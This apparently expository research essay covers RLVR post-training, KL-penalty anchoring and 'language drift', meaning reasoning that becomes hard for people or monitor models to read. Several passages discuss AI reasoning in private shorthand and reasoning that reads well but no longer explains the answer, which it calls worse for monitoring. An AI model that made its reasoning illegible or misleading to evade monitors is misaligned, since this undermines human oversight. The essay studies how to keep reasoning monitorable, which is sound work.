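Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to do new things or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a study for each view. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions and found that the base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts at each problem. We would expect this if training had concentrated probability on solutions the base model already had and lost some others. The ProRL team reported new behaviour after prolonged training on reasoning tasks that were unfamiliar to the base model.

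The results of Jiao and colleagues give the second view some support. On all four of their benchmarks, the trained models beat the original model at every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 32. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 3% chance of solving it within 32, so this test can hardly distinguish a rare ability from a missing one.

For the price of an anchor, the rarity matters more than the label. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 unit of reward and a wrong one earns nothing. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives:

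| How often the reference succeeds | Divergence needed to succeed always (nats) | Best success rate at β = 0.1 | Best success rate at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 0.002% | 33% |

A fairly tight anchor should reduce capability only slightly once training has converged if RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable. But if RLVR helps mainly by finding solutions the reference model would almost never produce, the same anchor removes most of the benefit, because it suppresses good solutions as well as exploits.

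Jiao and colleagues lost 5.4 points at β = 0.1, which looks large next to the upper rows of the table. Training stops well before the optimum, so part of that drop may come from slower learning rather than from any ability the penalty ruled out. Their recipe also puts the penalty in the loss function, which trains towards a slightly different optimum from the one in the table.

The two views differ less for long solutions. Take a proof with eight difficult steps, and suppose the reference gets each one right 10% of the time. It can do every step, but it completes the whole proof only once in 100 million attempts. Making the proof reliable requires 18.4 nats of divergence from the reference, nearly all of it at eight places in the text. Jiao and colleagues cite token-level analyses that fit this picture, in which a few high-divergence positions account for much of RLVR's improvement. The penalty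 therefore falls most heavily on those positions.

### Three theorems about language drift

Training can also change the language a model reasons in. According to Jiao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plans in its own algebraic shorthand when solving puzzle games. This is a problem for oversight because other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

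Sullivan and Koller argue that the problem is built into RLVR. They define language drift as KL(human to model), the divergence of the model from an ideal distribution of human writing, averaged over prompts. The distribution covers the reasoning and the final answer together. They then prove three theorems:

1. RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof imagines a policy that writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the initial model never lowers the reward, because the reward checks only the answer. Meanwhile everything a person would normally write becomes vanishingly rare, so the drift grows without limit.
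2. SFT permits only limited drift. Its training examples come from a fixed distribution, and the model has to keep predicting them at least as well as it did at the start. It therefore can't abandon that kind of text entirely.
3. Any limit on drift also limits reward. A perfect policy never gives a wrong answer, whereas people sometimes do, so the perfect policy's drift is infinite. Take the best policy within some finite limit and mix in a little of the perfect one. The reward goes up, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

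Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance, at least when using RLVR to push models beyond their existing capabilities.

### Does limiting drift have to limit reward?

The theorems are correct as stated, but they don't fully support this conclusion about readable reasoning. KL(human to model) is a forward KL, so it mainly penalizes a model for dropping human behaviour. A model that always wrote the same clear solution to a given problem would have infinite drift, because it would never produce the other things people write. The proof of the first theorem would work just as well with the clearest possible reasoning in place of the strangest.

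The third theorem doesn't involve the model's reasoning. A model that reasoned exactly as people do but always stated the right answer would still have infinite drift, because people sometimes state wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may lie entirely in the answers and that they haven't established how steeply the cost rises.

For an idealized model that can adopt any distribution, we can calculate it. Suppose people answer a question correctly with probability h, and we want the model to do so with probability s. The smallest possible drift is

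h × ln(h/s) + (1 − h) × ln[(1 − h)/(1 − s)]

The model achieves this by giving right answers more often and wrong ones less often, while keeping people's reasoning for each answer unchanged.

| Required accuracy | Smallest drift if people are right 50% of the time (nats) | Smallest drift if people are right 1% of the time (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 2.8 | 6.8 |
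| 99.99% | 3.9 | 9.1 |

The drift goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, but very slowly. Each tenfold reduction in errors adds at most 2.3 nats over the whole response. A limit of 5 nats would allow 99% accuracy in both columns, with reasoning that a person might have written. A real network can't reshape its probabilities this precisely, so its drift could be much higher. The theorem doesn't settle this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

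Sullivan and Koller reply that when a problem is so hard that people nearly always get it wrong, their reasoning about it is usually mistaken. A model that writes such reasoning and then gives the right answer must be using the words in a different sense or getting the answer some other way. The idealized model avoids this by using the rare human reasoning that leads to the right answer, but a real model may not be able to find that reasoning.

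An anchor could worsen the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where the model is rewarded for matching the most common answer among its own attempts. It argues that a per-token KL penalty then encourages the policy to change its few answer tokens and leave its reasoning alone, since every changed token adds to the penalty. The proof is loose, because one large change can add more to the penalty than many small ones. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain adds 13.8 nats, while shifting 500 reasoning tokens by 0.02 nats each adds 10. Still, where the argument holds, the reasoning reads well but no longer explains the answer. For someone monitoring the model, that may be worse than reasoning that is obviously strange.

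The first theorem also assumes training with no KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under a penalty on KL(learned to reference) gives every response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability. Its drift from human writing can therefore exceed the reference's by at most 1/β. This limit is a substantial restriction at β = 0.1, where it is 10 nats, but it restricts a response of ordinary length little at β = 0.001, where it is 1,000 nats.

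### What happened to small models

Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift appears when a task is new to the model. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using either SFT on written solutions or RLVR with the DAPO algorithm. They ran each combination of model and method five times. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and had three small chat models guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

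In the last two columns, a negative number means that RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than SFT reasoning from a checkpoint of similar accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility to chat models, RLVR minus SFT | Legibility to other runs of the same kind, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
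| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Qwen could already do much of the task before training. It often gave the right answer but then went on to invent and answer more questions, so the scoring program picked up the wrong final answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow, while Qwen's did not. Different RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning than SFT runs were, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. If that holds for larger models, another run of the same model trained on the same data may not make a good monitor.

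The pattern fits the hypothesis, but only one of the three models had little to learn, and it came from a different family from the other two. The evidence that Llama learned something new is also weak. Its accuracy rose from 8%, counting both its first and last answers, to 23%. A model with an 8% chance of solving each problem will solve about 22% of them within three attempts, so Llama could have made the same gain by becoming more reliable at what it could already do. SFT also had an advantage in legibility because it trained the models to imitate clear written solutions.

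The drift was also mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 with a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama model called the $100 "the cost of the dog" but still reached the right answer, $70. In another, it wrote "2 − 25 = 23". The reasoning is sloppy, but a person can follow it. Sullivan and Koller say their models didn't become as illegible as some leading ones. Their experiments had no KL penalty and didn't test the third theorem, which they plan to test later.

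Other evidence does suggest that making reasoning readable can lower a model's performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that rewarding its model for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. They also cite Jose (2025), who removed the illegible passages from leading models' reasoning and found that the models' performance dropped considerably.

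But the loss of capability depends on the method. Jiao and colleagues anchored their model by having it write every training solution together with a frozen copy of the original model. A coin flip determined which of the two wrote each word. The solution earned a reward if the final answer was correct, and training updated the model only on the words it had written. The model therefore did better when the frozen copy could continue its reasoning partway through. They allowed a switch at every word because a model that hands over only at the end of a sentence could keep control by never finishing one.

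The resulting model solved 54.9% of problems within four attempts when working alone, compared with 55.6% after ordinary training, a difference well within the error. The original model's surprise fell from 0.129 to 0.118 nats per token, which is most of the improvement that the strong KL penalty achieved, without the loss of 5.4 points. When the two models alternated lines of reasoning, the pair kept 99.8% of the trained model's solo score, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. Training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8.

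Some of the improvement was only in style. The ordinarily trained model overused headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while the jointly trained one favoured phrases that connect one step to the next. Text that a 4-billion-parameter model can predict is also not necessarily text that a person can understand. Jiao and colleagues would like to try partners that imitate people of different skill levels, but they don't think good enough imitations exist yet.
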